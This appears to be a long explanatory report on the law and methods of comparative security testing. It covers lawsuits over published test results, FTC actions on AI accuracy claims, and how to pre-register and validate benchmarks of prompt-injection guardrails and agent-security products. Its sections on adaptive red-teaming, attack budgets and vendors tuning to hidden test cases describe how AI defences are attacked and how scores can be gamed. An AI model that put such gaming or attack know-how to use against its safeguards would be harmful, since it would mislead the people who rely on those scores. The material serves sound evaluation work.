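The companies settled the lawsuit confidentially in May 2019. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes the laboratory's statement that its testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". NSS Labs withdrew the result and apologised.

The case shows that a court may decline to stop publication of a result that the tester later withdraws. The judge had to decide only whether to silence the laboratory before a trial, not whether its score was right, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the court was wrong. It also doesn't establish what Falcon's score should have been. An admission of error is usually strong evidence because it damages the person making it, but this one was part of a deal that ended two lawsuits, and outsiders can't tell how much new evidence and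 legal costs each contributed to it.

The public argument the court hoped for was also limited. The companies exchanged blog posts, but Phatak said the lawsuit restricted what NSS Labs could say. When the court refused to delay the report, it accepted that buyers lose interest in results for outdated products. For the same reason, the correction, which came 27 months after publication, was of little use to the vendor or to anyone who had relied on the original score.

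By then NSS Labs had changed its 2019 test to remove the names of vendors that received low scores and "Caution" ratings, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. Jason Brvenik, its new chief executive, described this as "promote, not demote". Withholding the names gives vendors less reason to sue, though the timing does not prove that the litigation caused the change. Buyers also can't tell whether a product that isn't named did badly or wasn't in the test.

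### The antitrust suit

In September 2018, during the first dispute, NSS Labs sued three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and AMTSO, the testing standards body. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that didn't follow AMTSO's new testing standard, and that their licences banned comparative tests. It objected to the standard because testers had to give vendors a test plan in advance, which it likened to showing students the exam questions. AMTSO denied the claims and said that testers and vendors had written the standard together.

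NSS Labs and CrowdStrike ended their part of this suit with the 2019 settlement. That August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims against the other defendants in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The complaint contained no facts suggesting that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs had also failed to define the market properly or to explain how competition as a whole, rather than just its own business, had suffered.

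The laboratory had argued that the boycott was illegal "per se", meaning that a court should condemn it without examining its effects. The judge disagreed because AMTSO had plausibly justified the standard by arguing that testing is fairer when testers and vendors communicate. AMTSO also claimed protection under a law that shields standards bodies from per se claims. The US Department of Justice told the court that AMTSO might not qualify, and the judge left that question open.

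NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in September (MLex, *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others*, 2019). The defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), reports that NSS Labs withdrew the case on 3 December, one day before its response was due. NSS Labs (2019) said it did so because AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and vendors were cooperating better with testers. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

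No court therefore decided whether the vendors had boycotted NSS Labs, or whether an agreement among competing vendors to ban comparative tests would break antitrust law. The dismissal is somewhat reassuring for bodies that write voluntary testing standards, but vendors who agree among themselves to punish testers for ignoring such a standard would be taking a larger risk.

### When a comparison is advertising

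The Delaware court refused CrowdStrike's request and contrasted the case with *Groupe SEB v. Euro-Pro*, a 2014 case about steam irons. Euro-Pro had claimed on its packaging that its irons produced more powerful steam than a rival's, and an appeals court upheld an order against those claims. Euro-Pro used the comparison to sell its own irons, whereas NSS Labs published a test of other companies' products.

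The Lanham Act, a US federal statute, lets companies sue over false or misleading statements of fact, but only in "commercial advertising or promotion". In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), an appeals court applied the act to a scientific article that compared medicines. It held that conclusions drawn from non-fraudulent data on a genuinely disputed scientific question could not support a false-advertising claim, and neither could a vendor's promotional material that accurately repeated those conclusions.

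A publisher can't gain this protection just by calling itself independent. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), another appeals court revived a claim against the publisher of a guide to nutritional supplements. The publisher presented the guide as objective, but a supplement maker alleged that a competitor had secretly paid for a top rating. A security laboratory that hid a similar arrangement with a vendor could face the same claim. Most vendor-funded tests don't involve such an arrangement, particularly if the laboratory discloses the funding and the vendor has no say in the scores.

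A vendor's own benchmark of its product against named rivals is much closer to advertising, even when formatted as a research paper. Courts would consider who distributed it and why. Sales staff who send the paper to prospective customers are plainly using it to sell.

### What "tests prove" commits an advertiser to

A company that sues over an advertisement under the Lanham Act normally has to prove that the claim is false, not just unsupported. If the advertisement says that "tests prove" the claim, the company can instead win by showing that the tests were too unreliable to support the conclusion or that they measured something else.

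In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), an appeals court upheld an order against advertisements claiming that tests proved Quaker State's motor oil protected engines better than other leading brands. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster after a cold start. They did not show less wear, because oil left from the previous journey protected the engine in the meantime.

A guardrail vendor would run the same risk if its advertising used the share of attacks flagged by its filter as proof that agents are safer. It could lose a case over that claim even if every published figure was correct.

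False-advertising law does much less to restrict the broadest claims. American courts treat vague boasts as "puffery", on the theory that reasonable buyers don't rely on them. "The most secure AI platform" may count as puffery, while "blocks 12% more attacks than product B" is a factual claim that a rival can challenge. The claim that needs the most evidence may therefore carry the least legal risk. If a vendor adds "as independent tests prove" to its boast, however, a rival can challenge that specific claim about the tests.

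### The FTC's evidence rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act without a complaint from a competitor. Under a policy statement it issued in 1984, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company says that tests prove the claim, it must have at least the evidence it says it has. Whether a basis is reasonable depends on factors including the harm a false claim would cause and the amount of evidence experts in the field would expect.

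The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, is the one most like a dispute about guardrails. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, according to the National Law Review. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. Fomin's prompt-injection detectors also did worse on datasets excluded from their training.

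A final order approved by the FTC in August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado and doesn't specify how many test cases or which controls would be enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard for AI performance claims is still developing, and companies will probably need information about both testing and training.

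A second case involved the independence of a test. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that thousands of schools and other venues use to detect weapons. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. A scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and half of its alarms or scans were reportedly wrong.

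The announcement does not specify which of these its "50% false alarm rate" refers to. Either way, a vendor that advertised the detection rate from the high setting and the false alarm rate from a lower one would be describing performance that the product does not achieve at either setting.

Evolv had also promoted a report on its scanners, written by a university-style research centre for sports security, as the work of a "fully independent third party".

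The FTC's complaint alleged that Evolv had helped the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security design the experiment and had worked with it to remove negative findings. Evolv had also sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, according to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Vendors often have good reasons to help a tester set up their products, but the FTC objected that Evolv hid its role while advertising the test as independent.

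The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, the BBC reported, so no court ruled on the allegations. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* quotes a company statement saying that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of Evolv's technology.

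### Whether the FTC still enforces the rule

In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which had barred the company from offering an AI service for writing customer reviews. The complaint had relied partly on the possibility that customers would use the service to write fake reviews. The FTC concluded that the complaint described no violation because it did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone.

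DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, argues that the agency has stopped treating AI tools as unlawful because of what users might do with them, but still acts against companies that lie about what their products can do. He cites the Workado order as an example of the current approach. A later case is consistent with this reading. On 27 August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly making false claims that their AI advertising service could listen to conversations through people's devices.

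Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* expresses less confidence that the older orders will survive. Its author counts more cases reopened by the FTC in 2025 than in any previous year and writes that "little should be considered safe". DiResta's distinction is more persuasive for Workado and Evolv, because both cases concerned what the companies said about their own products. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported the Evolv complaint in full. A security vendor would be unwise to assume that the policy change lets it publish accuracy figures it can't support.

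Competitors can also take a dispute to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that recommends changes to advertisements. In September 2026 it ruled on advertising claims by Starkey, which had used an AI tool to test its hearing aids and relied on the results to claim they were better than competitors' products. *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the body told companies to validate AI-based testing for the specific claims they make. Starkey agreed to modify or drop the disputed claims. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that uses a language model to judge which attacks succeeded and then advertises the scores.

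### Comparative advertising in the European Union

In the European Union, Directive 2006/114/EC allows an advertiser to compare its product with a competitor's only if the comparison is not misleading and the products meet the same needs or serve the same purpose. The advertiser must compare them objectively, on features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative", and must not discredit or denigrate the competitor.

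These conditions would rule out several practices that produce false rankings. A vendor that compares its agent-security product with a rival's text filter may be comparing products with different purposes. One that publishes only the test suite it won would struggle to argue that the result is representative. The directive also requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence from advertisers for factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. A vendor therefore can't rely on its rival's inability to prove the claim false.

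The requirement that a comparison be verifiable can be hard to meet for security tests. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who doesn't list the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how they can check them. A vendor may have good reasons not to release working attacks, but it takes a legal risk if it advertises a comparison that nobody outside the company can check. Giving the test cases to an independent reviewer would help, though it might not satisfy a court that expected customers to be able to check too.

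The directive covers statements that a business makes to promote goods or services. A university's ranking of guardrails would normally fall outside it, although national laws on defamation or unfair competition might still apply. But a vendor that uses the ranking in an advertisement has to meet the directive's conditions.

### Licences that forbid benchmarks

Vendors can also use contracts to try to prevent unfavourable comparisons. Licence terms that ban customers from publishing test results are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he published a benchmark in which Oracle's database performed badly, and Oracle responded by adding a ban on such publications to its licence.

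The best-known ruling on a ban of this kind involved Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software. The company printed a notice on its disks and download page telling customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In 1999 an online magazine asked permission to review the company's firewall, was refused, and included it in a comparison of six products anyway. Network Associates protested and quoted the notice, which led New York's attorney general to investigate and eventually sue the company.

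In *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* (2003), Justice Marilyn Shafer ordered the company to stop using the notice. She found it deceptive because it described the bans as "rules and regulations", while the licence itself contained no such bans and claimed to be the entire agreement. Customers could therefore have concluded that some outside law prohibited reviews. Her reasoning was narrower than many accounts of the case suggest, and she did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is void. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it came from a trial-level court.

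The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further by voiding standard-form contract terms that stop people from reviewing or assessing what they bought. The Delaware court cited it as evidence that the public has an interest in product tests. But the Act protects individuals who had no real chance to negotiate, so a laboratory that signs a negotiated business contract may not be able to rely on it.

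Vendors' concern behind these bans is reasonable, because a tester can use an old version or the wrong settings. NSS Labs, for example, eventually admitted to a configuration error with Falcon. But a ban on publication suppresses accurate tests along with careless ones, and it lets the vendor approve only the results it likes. Network Associates replaced its notice with a milder request that testers first contact the company to confirm they had the current version.

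Amazon Web Services, which sells a guardrail, has also used less restrictive terms. These terms allow customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let Amazon benchmark the customers' own products in return. The disclosure requirement makes errors easier to find, but it could prevent testers from withholding dangerous attacks. Other vendors' terms differ and can change at any time, so testers need to read the terms that apply on the day of the test and keep a copy.

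A laboratory that tests a guardrail using a customer's copy may expose that customer to a breach-of-contract claim from the vendor. In the Falcon case, the Delaware court observed that if anyone had broken CrowdStrike's standard terms, it was the company that supplied the software to NSS Labs.

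## Publishing the method before the results

CrowdStrike and NSS Labs argued about Falcon's settings, the unfinished parts of the test and the laboratory's right to run it. Publishing a detailed plan before the test would have revealed most of these disagreements while NSS Labs could still act on them. It would also have limited the choices made after the scores were known, such as thresholds, exclusions and scoring rules, which can change the products' ranking.

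Pre-registration means fixing and time-stamping the questions, cases, scoring and analysis before anyone sees a result. Testers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can then see where they did.

### What a registration has to fix

The table shows what a registration might contain for an invented comparison of guardrails A and B, and what a tester could do later if an entry were missing.

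| Item | Entry in the registration | What the tester could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A blocks more indirect injections than B in an email agent | Switch to whichever type of attack shows a gap |
| Products and versions | A 4.2 and B 3.1; for cloud services, the dates of all runs | Rerun one product after an update |
| Configuration | Each vendor's documented defaults; both products see every tool output | Lower one product's threshold |
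| Cases | 200 attacks drawn at random from 1,000, ten for each of 20 ideas; 300 harmless emails | Add cases that one product handles well |
| Attack budget | Five attempts per case against each product | Keep trying against one product only |
| Stopping rule | Stop when every case has run | Stop when the preferred product is ahead |
| Scoring | A block counts only if the product, not the model, stopped the attack | Count the model's refusals as blocks |
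| Exclusions | Drop inert cases and server failures for both products | Drop only the cases that one product missed |
| Analysis | Paired difference, grouped by idea, with a 95% interval; no ranking if the interval includes zero | Try several analyses and print the best |

Two analysts can check the plan's wording by separately scoring the same made-up results. If their scores differ, the plan still leaves a choice to the analyst.

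Testers easily forget the stopping rule. Suppose products A and B are equally good, and the tester looks at the results after each fifth of the cases and stops as soon as either has a statistically significant lead. Each look carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in five looks is about 14%. To avoid this, the tester can run every case before looking, or register a stricter threshold for each look.

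The scoring formula needs the same precision. *AgentShield Benchmark*, a public leaderboard of seven agent-security products with 537 test cases, subtracts points for blocking harmless requests. The penalty is the false positive rate raised to the power of 1.3, then multiplied by 40. StackOne Defender is third with 79.8 points and Lakera Guard fourth with 79.4. If the multiplier were 36, Lakera would be third. With no penalty at all, a classifier from the company deepset would score slightly higher than AgentGuard, the product in first place.

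A product should lose points for interrupting legitimate work, and multipliers of 36 and 40 are both defensible. Readers need a dated plan to be sure that the maintainer chose the multiplier before seeing which products it helped.

### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase procedure for planning and reporting tests of any kind of AI system, with registration at the end of phase 3. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, and most of the others work at universities.

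In Phase 1, which covers goals, the tester writes down the purpose of the test, then the technical objectives, then the resources, constraints and risks. Carro and colleagues separate purpose from objectives because many testers decide what to measure without stating why. In a guardrail comparison, the purpose might be to help a company choose a filter for its email agent, and the objective might be to estimate the difference in block rate to within 4 percentage points. Writing down the purpose would remind the tester to count the legitimate business emails that each filter blocks.

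In Phase 2, the design phase, the tester surveys existing methods, justifies a choice among them or builds a new one, and specifies how to analyse the data. Carro and colleagues ask for an "estimator", the main quantity the test will produce. They ask for one even in red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The aim is then to estimate risk from the probability and impact of the problems rather than the number found, which depends heavily on how long people looked.

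In phase 3 the tester drafts a project plan, circulates it for comment and submits it to a time-stamped repository. The registration can be public or private. A private one may satisfy a regulator who has access to it, but it doesn't help a buyer who reads only the scorecard.

Phase 4, data collection, starts with a pilot, and the tester documents any resulting changes. If the benchmark ranks products, the pilot should use test cases that are not in the full test, because a pilot on the real ones would reveal which product was ahead. The tester then runs the full test and cleans the data.

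The order of steps in Phase 5, the analysis, is a weakness for comparative tests. The tester explores the data, looks for unexpected patterns and adjusts the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. A tester who has already seen that B is ahead may find reasons to adjust the plan that they would not otherwise have thought of. Running the registered analysis first and exploring afterwards would avoid this.

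In phase 6 the tester draws conclusions, reviews the process, decides what to do next and completes the registration with a final report that explains every deviation. For a ranking, a good explanation would give the original rule, the new rule, the scores under both, the reason for the change, its date and what the tester had seen by then. Dropping six cases after a server failure is much easier to justify if the tester did it before opening the results.

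Someone could also run a test, pick the best result and then "register" the plan that produced it. Carro and colleagues suggest inviting feedback on the registered plan, because a reviewer may ask for changes that a tester could not make after finishing the test. Even small changes would work if the reviewer can insist on them.

The paper applies the procedure to six examples. Five are existing studies that the researchers rewrote in the new format from incomplete information, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples suggest that the format can fit very different tests, but they provide no evidence that testers who follow it get more accurate results.

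### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Carro and colleagues draw on other sciences for evidence that registration helps, and write that it tends to reduce false positives. Most jurisdictions require drug developers to register their trials, and these developers have much the same reason to hide unfavorable results as security vendors do.

Two well-known comparisons link registering methods in advance with fewer positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that large, publicly funded heart trials in the United States reported benefits much less often after 2000, when registration was becoming routine. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that registered reports in psychology, which journals review and accept before the results exist, supported their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers did.

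Selective reporting would explain both patterns, but registration was not assigned at random in either comparison, and other explanations are plausible. Care for heart patients improved over the same decades, so a new treatment had less room to show a benefit. Psychologists may choose the registered format for replications or for ideas they already doubt. A registered report also comes with a journal's promise to publish whatever the result, which may matter more than the time stamp. Security testers who register a plan have no such promise and can still withhold a disappointing result.

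Part of the argument for registering security benchmarks is simple arithmetic, so the argument doesn't depend on these studies. If the vendor in the earlier example has to name one of the ten suites beforehand, its chance of getting a win to advertise falls from 89% to 20%. Nobody seems to have measured how often vendors choose a suite after seeing the results, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

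### AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard

Laboratories that test ordinary security software already have a form of registration. AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard, now in version 1.3, has them announce public tests and post their plans in advance. NSS Labs attacked this practice in its 2018 antitrust suit.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records the steps of one completed test of Windows security products. The laboratory MRG Effitas notified vendors and posted its plan on 20 May 2026, then started the test on 26 May. Of the eight vendors, Avast and Avira chose to be "participants", a status that gives vendors guaranteed rights in return for certain attestations. The other six were "included", meaning that the laboratory tested their products without their having chosen that status.

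Vendors could comment from the day of the notice until publication on 24 August, and again until 1 September. AMTSO then confirmed that the test complied with the Standard and posted a compliance report.

Vendors can be included without being participants, so a company can't keep its product out of a test by declining to take part. This avoids the bias that voluntary participation may have introduced into Palit and Woods's comparison. Included vendors have some opportunity to point out a wrong setting during the commentary periods. The six days between notice and start left little time to do this before the test began, but the first commentary period ran for another three months.

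AMTSO's confirmation is useful to a buyer because it shows that the laboratory followed an agreed testing protocol. It does not guarantee that the attacks worked or that the differences between products were larger than chance would produce.

### SecureIQLab's plan of March 2026

The laboratory SecureIQLab used the same Standard for a test of AI security products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including Check Point's Lakera, Google's Model Armor and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. It schedules the main testing from 18 May, disputes from 22 June and publication on 20 July.

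The plan describes 32 scenarios. Eight cover what users send to an AI application, 13 cover what the model sends back, and three cover the documents it retrieves. The remaining eight test for false positives, for example by asking for a summary of a long contract or quoting an attack in a security training course. SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended defaults and no custom tuning, and discloses any exceptions. Vendors get their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them.

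Each attack outcome has a fixed score:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The product blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| The product blocks the attack but doesn't log it | 75% |
| The product logs the attack but lets it through | 25% |
| The product does neither | 0% |

Because SecureIQLab published this scale in advance, it can't easily adjust the scale to favour a product. But two products can earn the same total with very different results. A product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%, and so does one that logs every attack but lets a third of them through. Logging deserves some credit because investigators need records, but a buyer whose agent can transfer money would hardly consider these products equal. Publishing the four counts separately would show the difference.

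The plan leaves open several choices that could decide the ranking. It does not say how many cases each scenario will have, and it refers readers to the laboratory for details of the scenarios. It calls for "multiple iterations" of each case but does not say how many, or how to score an attack that a product blocks in three runs out of five. Scores will be weighted by "risk impact and enterprise relevance", but the plan does not give the weights. Suppose one product fails only the scenario on request floods and another fails only the one on fabricated citations. With equal weights they would tie, so any difference in rank would come from the unpublished weights.

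The outcome scale doesn't fit the false positive scenarios either. Blocking and logging a harmless request is the wrong result, yet it would earn 100% on the scale as written. SecureIQLab presumably reverses the scale for these cases, but it should have written that down. The plan also has no margins of error, no minimum gap for ranking one product above another, and no run with the product switched off.

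SecureIQLab can evidently supply some of these numbers, since it reported 1,608 attack payloads and 1,487 harmless requests for a test of twelve products that protect web applications. Such counts help readers judge a finished test, but readers can't tell from them whether the laboratory set them before it saw the scores.

The rules on withdrawal leave another gap. A vendor can ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute phase ends, even after it has received its results. It needs one of three grounds: the product is out of scope, it isn't generally available, or SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. The third ground could cover almost anything. Vendors that withdraw after testing are listed as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know a result is missing. Settling scope and availability before the first attack would make most late withdrawals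 unnecessary.

SecureIQLab also promises not to change results after publishing the final reports. This protects the scores from vendors who keep complaining, but errors can surface late, as they did with Falcon. A plan should include a procedure for dated public corrections.

SecureIQLab's publicity piece *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) described the method as "AMTSO-compliant" on 25 March, before testing had begun. The plan more accurately says that SecureIQLab designed the test to comply. The attestation at the end of the plan gives the wrong AMTSO test number, TP158, which belongs to the laboratory's earlier test of cloud firewalls. AMTSO lists the AI test as TP193. The error doesn't affect the scores, but anyone who looks up the number will find a different test.

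As of early October 2026, SecureIQLab does not appear to have published results or a compliance report for the AI test, more than two months after the planned date. The plan allows the dates to change. SecureIQLab (2026) finished its earlier cloud firewall tests on 22 October 2025 and published the comparison almost five months later. A similar interval would put the AI results in November.

The delay also shows one benefit of registration. Without the published plan, nobody outside the laboratory and the vendors would know that results were due. If the results never appear, or cover 11 products instead of 18, buyers can ask why.

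SecureIQLab publicly committed itself to a list of candidate products, default settings and an outcome scale before testing. None of the five scorecards discussed earlier mentions a plan published in advance. But SecureIQLab's plan leaves out the weights, the number of runs and the rule for combining them, so two analysts could follow it faithfully and still rank the products differently.

### NSS Labs' method

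NSS Labs (2026) announced its method on 28 April and invited comments from vendors and companies until 15 May. Consultation lets vendors point out a mistaken assumption before it lowers anyone's score. It also gives vendors more influence than buyers, because vendors have more staff and more money at stake, so a laboratory should publish the comments and its replies.

The laboratory plans "hundreds of thousands of attack variations" across eight areas. That number alone is a poor guide to how much information the test can provide. If 200,000 variations came from 20 ideas, and results for variations of the same idea had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 40 independent attacks. It would be more useful to register the number of ideas and the method of turning them into variations.

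NSS Labs will test each product on the features that its vendor publicly documents, and it does not aim to declare a single winner. This is fair to a product that filters text and was never meant to supervise an agent's tools. But products will face different tests, so their overall scores would not be comparable. The laboratory should record each product's list of features before testing starts. Otherwise a vendor could remove a weak feature from its documentation and argue that it should not count.

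Vendors do not see all the test cases in advance. But NSS Labs promises a "repeatable" way of measuring products, and outsiders cannot repeat a test without seeing its cases. A laboratory can keep the cases secret during the test and release them afterwards, if it can show that it hasn't changed them in between.

### How a hash commits a tester to hidden cases

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a string of 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

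Suppose a tester has 200 hidden attacks. They put the attacks, the scoring program and a long random number in one file, calculate its hash and publish the hash with the plan. After the test they release the file, including the random number. Anyone can then calculate the hash again, and if it matches, the tester has not changed the file since publishing the hash. Without the random number, a vendor who suspected that the file contained a particular public suite could hash that suite and look for a match.

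Some attacks are too dangerous to release, and a tester may want to keep others for later. The tester can instead hash each attack separately with its own random number, publish all 200 hashes, and reveal only some of the attacks after the test. The choice of which to reveal has to depend on something outside the tester's control, such as a lottery draw on a date named in the plan. If the tester had secretly replaced 20 of the 200 attacks, revealing 30 at random would expose at least one replacement about 97% of the time.

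If the cases don't need to be secret, the tester can publish them. *Guard Research*, a vendor's page about protection for AI coding agents, offers a catalogue of 158 scenarios at a "pinned commit", a fixed version in a code repository identified by a hash of its contents. The vendor has not yet published a scored live run, so the cases became public before any scores did, although the vendor may have tried its own product on them privately.

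A matching hash does not prove that the test was sound or honestly run. The attacks may be inert or badly labelled. The tester may have shown the file to a favoured vendor, skipped some cases or invented the results. The tester may also have published hashes for ten different suites and later revealed only the one with the best result. Tying one hash to one announced test, for instance in AMTSO's listing, would make this kind of selection harder. Checking for the other problems requires raw logs and an outsider who has watched or repeated part of the test.

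*AgentShield Benchmark* also uses hashes, but to let vendors take part without revealing how their products work. The vendor first publishes a hash of its model. An "authority" then releases a random seed to select the cases. The vendor runs the test on its own machines and digitally signs the results. The benchmark also hashes the set of cases for each run, so readers can check which version a product was tested on.

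The protocol doesn't prove that results are legitimate, contrary to the site's claim. A signature shows who signed the results and whether anyone altered them afterwards, but not whether the registered model produced them. A vendor who controls the machine could write the answers by hand. Selecting cases at random also offers little protection, because all 537 cases are public and a vendor can train on every one of them.

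The selection seems to have had no effect in at least one category. AgentGuard scored 97.8% on jailbreaks, a category with 45 cases. With one run per case, passing 44 of 45 is the only way to get that percentage from 45 or fewer cases, so AgentGuard must have been tested on the full public set.

The benchmark's maintainer, who posts as doronp, discloses that he also runs AgentGuard and that it went through this protocol instead of the standard open adapters. To his credit, he has published the cases and scoring code and invites others to check them, which makes errors in the cases easier to find. This does not replace an independent run of AgentGuard, because the doubtful step took place on the vendor's own machine. If the maintainer was also the "authority", he controlled both sides of the exchange.

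### Whether notice lets vendors tune to the test

NSS Labs once compared publishing test plans in advance with showing students the exam questions. The comparison fits at least part of SecureIQLab's plan. Vendors had eight weeks between the notice and the main testing, and they knew one scenario would test whether a product mistakes an ordinary 16-digit number for a payment card number. Genuine card numbers satisfy a simple arithmetic check, so a vendor whose product didn't apply it could have added it well before May.

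That would be tuning to the test, but it would also help customers, because the product would stop blocking many of their order numbers. Preparing for a published category of attack usually improves a product, but learning the particular cases may not, as the gap between PIGuard's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo suggests.

The tester can therefore publish the categories, the scoring and a few sample cases, and release only a hash of the rest. Every vendor should get the same information. SecureIQLab's offer to discuss scenarios with anyone who contacts it could favour those who ask the best questions, unless it sends the answers to everyone.

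The samples can also help to detect tuning. Suppose the tester draws 100 public and 200 hidden attacks at random from the same collection, and a product blocks 95% of the public ones and 80% of the hidden ones. The 15-point gap, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points, is much too large to attribute to chance, and the hidden score is the one to publish.

Hidden test cases don't stay hidden for long. Many guardrails are cloud services, so the vendor's servers receive every attack during the test, and its engineers can read the logs the same day. The dispute process reveals more, since a vendor can't contest a missed attack without seeing it. A tester who retests products after disputes should use fresh cases, and next year's test needs a new set. Replacing the cases makes hidden suites expensive and scores from different years hard to compare.

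A vendor might also recognise the laboratory's account and apply stricter settings to it. Buying the product anonymously would prevent this, but the licence may forbid it, and the purchase could lead to a dispute like the Falcon case. Vendors also can't point out faulty test cases if the cases are kept secret. An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can look for faulty cases before the test, though the vendors then have to trust the reviewer.

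### Whether a plan can cover adaptive attacks

Testers who adapt their attacks to each product can't list the attacks in advance, because each one depends on how the product responded to the last. When SecureIQLab (2026) announced that its SOCx testing platform would handle the AI security test, its head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, warned that a platform using static scripts "will fall behind before results are published".

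SOCx uses AI agents that generate and adapt attacks during a test and learn from each engagement. The plan, however, calls for predefined test cases and isolates the vendors' environments from one another, partly to prevent "shared learning effects". If the agents keep what they learn, the last product will face a better attacker than the first. SecureIQLab may reset the agents between products, but the plan doesn't specify that. It also includes manual attacks but doesn't limit the testers' hours or attempts per product.

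The tester can't list the attacks in an adaptive test in advance, but can register who or what will attack, which tools and models they may use, what they know about each product, how many attempts and hours they get, and when they must stop. FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks shows that a tester can specify a process instead of a list of attacks. The tester would also set the order of the products at random and clear the AI agents' memory after each one. Human attackers can't forget what they have learned, so several of them should take part, each starting with a different product.

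Allowing more attempts against one product than another can reverse their ranking. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past product A and a 4% chance of getting past product B, and attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against A has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes 40 attempts against B has an 80% chance. A looks worse even though each attempt against it is half as likely to succeed.

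Giving both products the same number of attempts is fairer, but the number chosen may still determine which product performs better. Suppose product C always stops 90% of the attack goals and always fails on the other 10%, while product D lets through 2% of attempts on any goal. After one attempt per goal, attackers have reached 10% of their goals against C and 2% against D. D becomes the worse performer at the sixth attempt, and after 25 attempts attackers have reached 40% of their goals against D but still only 10% against C.

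Testers can deal with part of this by registering several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and publishing the success rate at each. Skill is harder to register, because two teams with the same 40 hours may differ widely in ability, and a team that knows one type of filter well will make products of that type look weak. A test with a limit of 100 attempts also can't establish what happens after 10,000. An assistant that reads email from strangers could face that many, while a tool that only a few employees can reach probably won't, so buyers have to decide which budget is closest to their own situation.

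## Checking the test suite before releasing scores

A tester can follow a registered plan exactly and still publish misleading scores, because choosing the test cases in advance doesn't show that they work. A validation gate is a set of checks that a test suite must pass before anyone publishes scores from it.

Much of the advice on such checks comes from AMTSO's draft guidelines of June 2026 for products that protect AI agents. AMTSO (2026) described the draft as "developed at speed" by its newest working group, and AMTSO (2026) reported the guidelines' approval in early September. Contributors include staff of vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and of laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. The draft sets no pass marks and doesn't specify which failures should stop publication, so the last column of this table goes beyond the draft.

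| Check | What the tester has to show | What a failure should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Live attacks | Each attack causes harm with the product off, before and after the test | Counting that case in any block rate |
| Harmless tasks | The agent finishes each task with the product off | Counting that task; if many fail, any false positive rate or overall score |
| Labels | Independent reviewers agree, and a random sample holds up | Scores for the category with the errors |
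| Judge | Its error rates for each product and type of attack | Any attack success rate that depends on the judge |
| Repeatability | A second run gives nearly the same scores | Ranking products whose scores are closer than two runs of one product |
| Containment | The test touched no real systems, and the agent found no leaked answers | The test itself, immediately |
| Outside review | Someone independent has rerun a sample of cases | Publication of the whole table |

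### Attacks that work without the product

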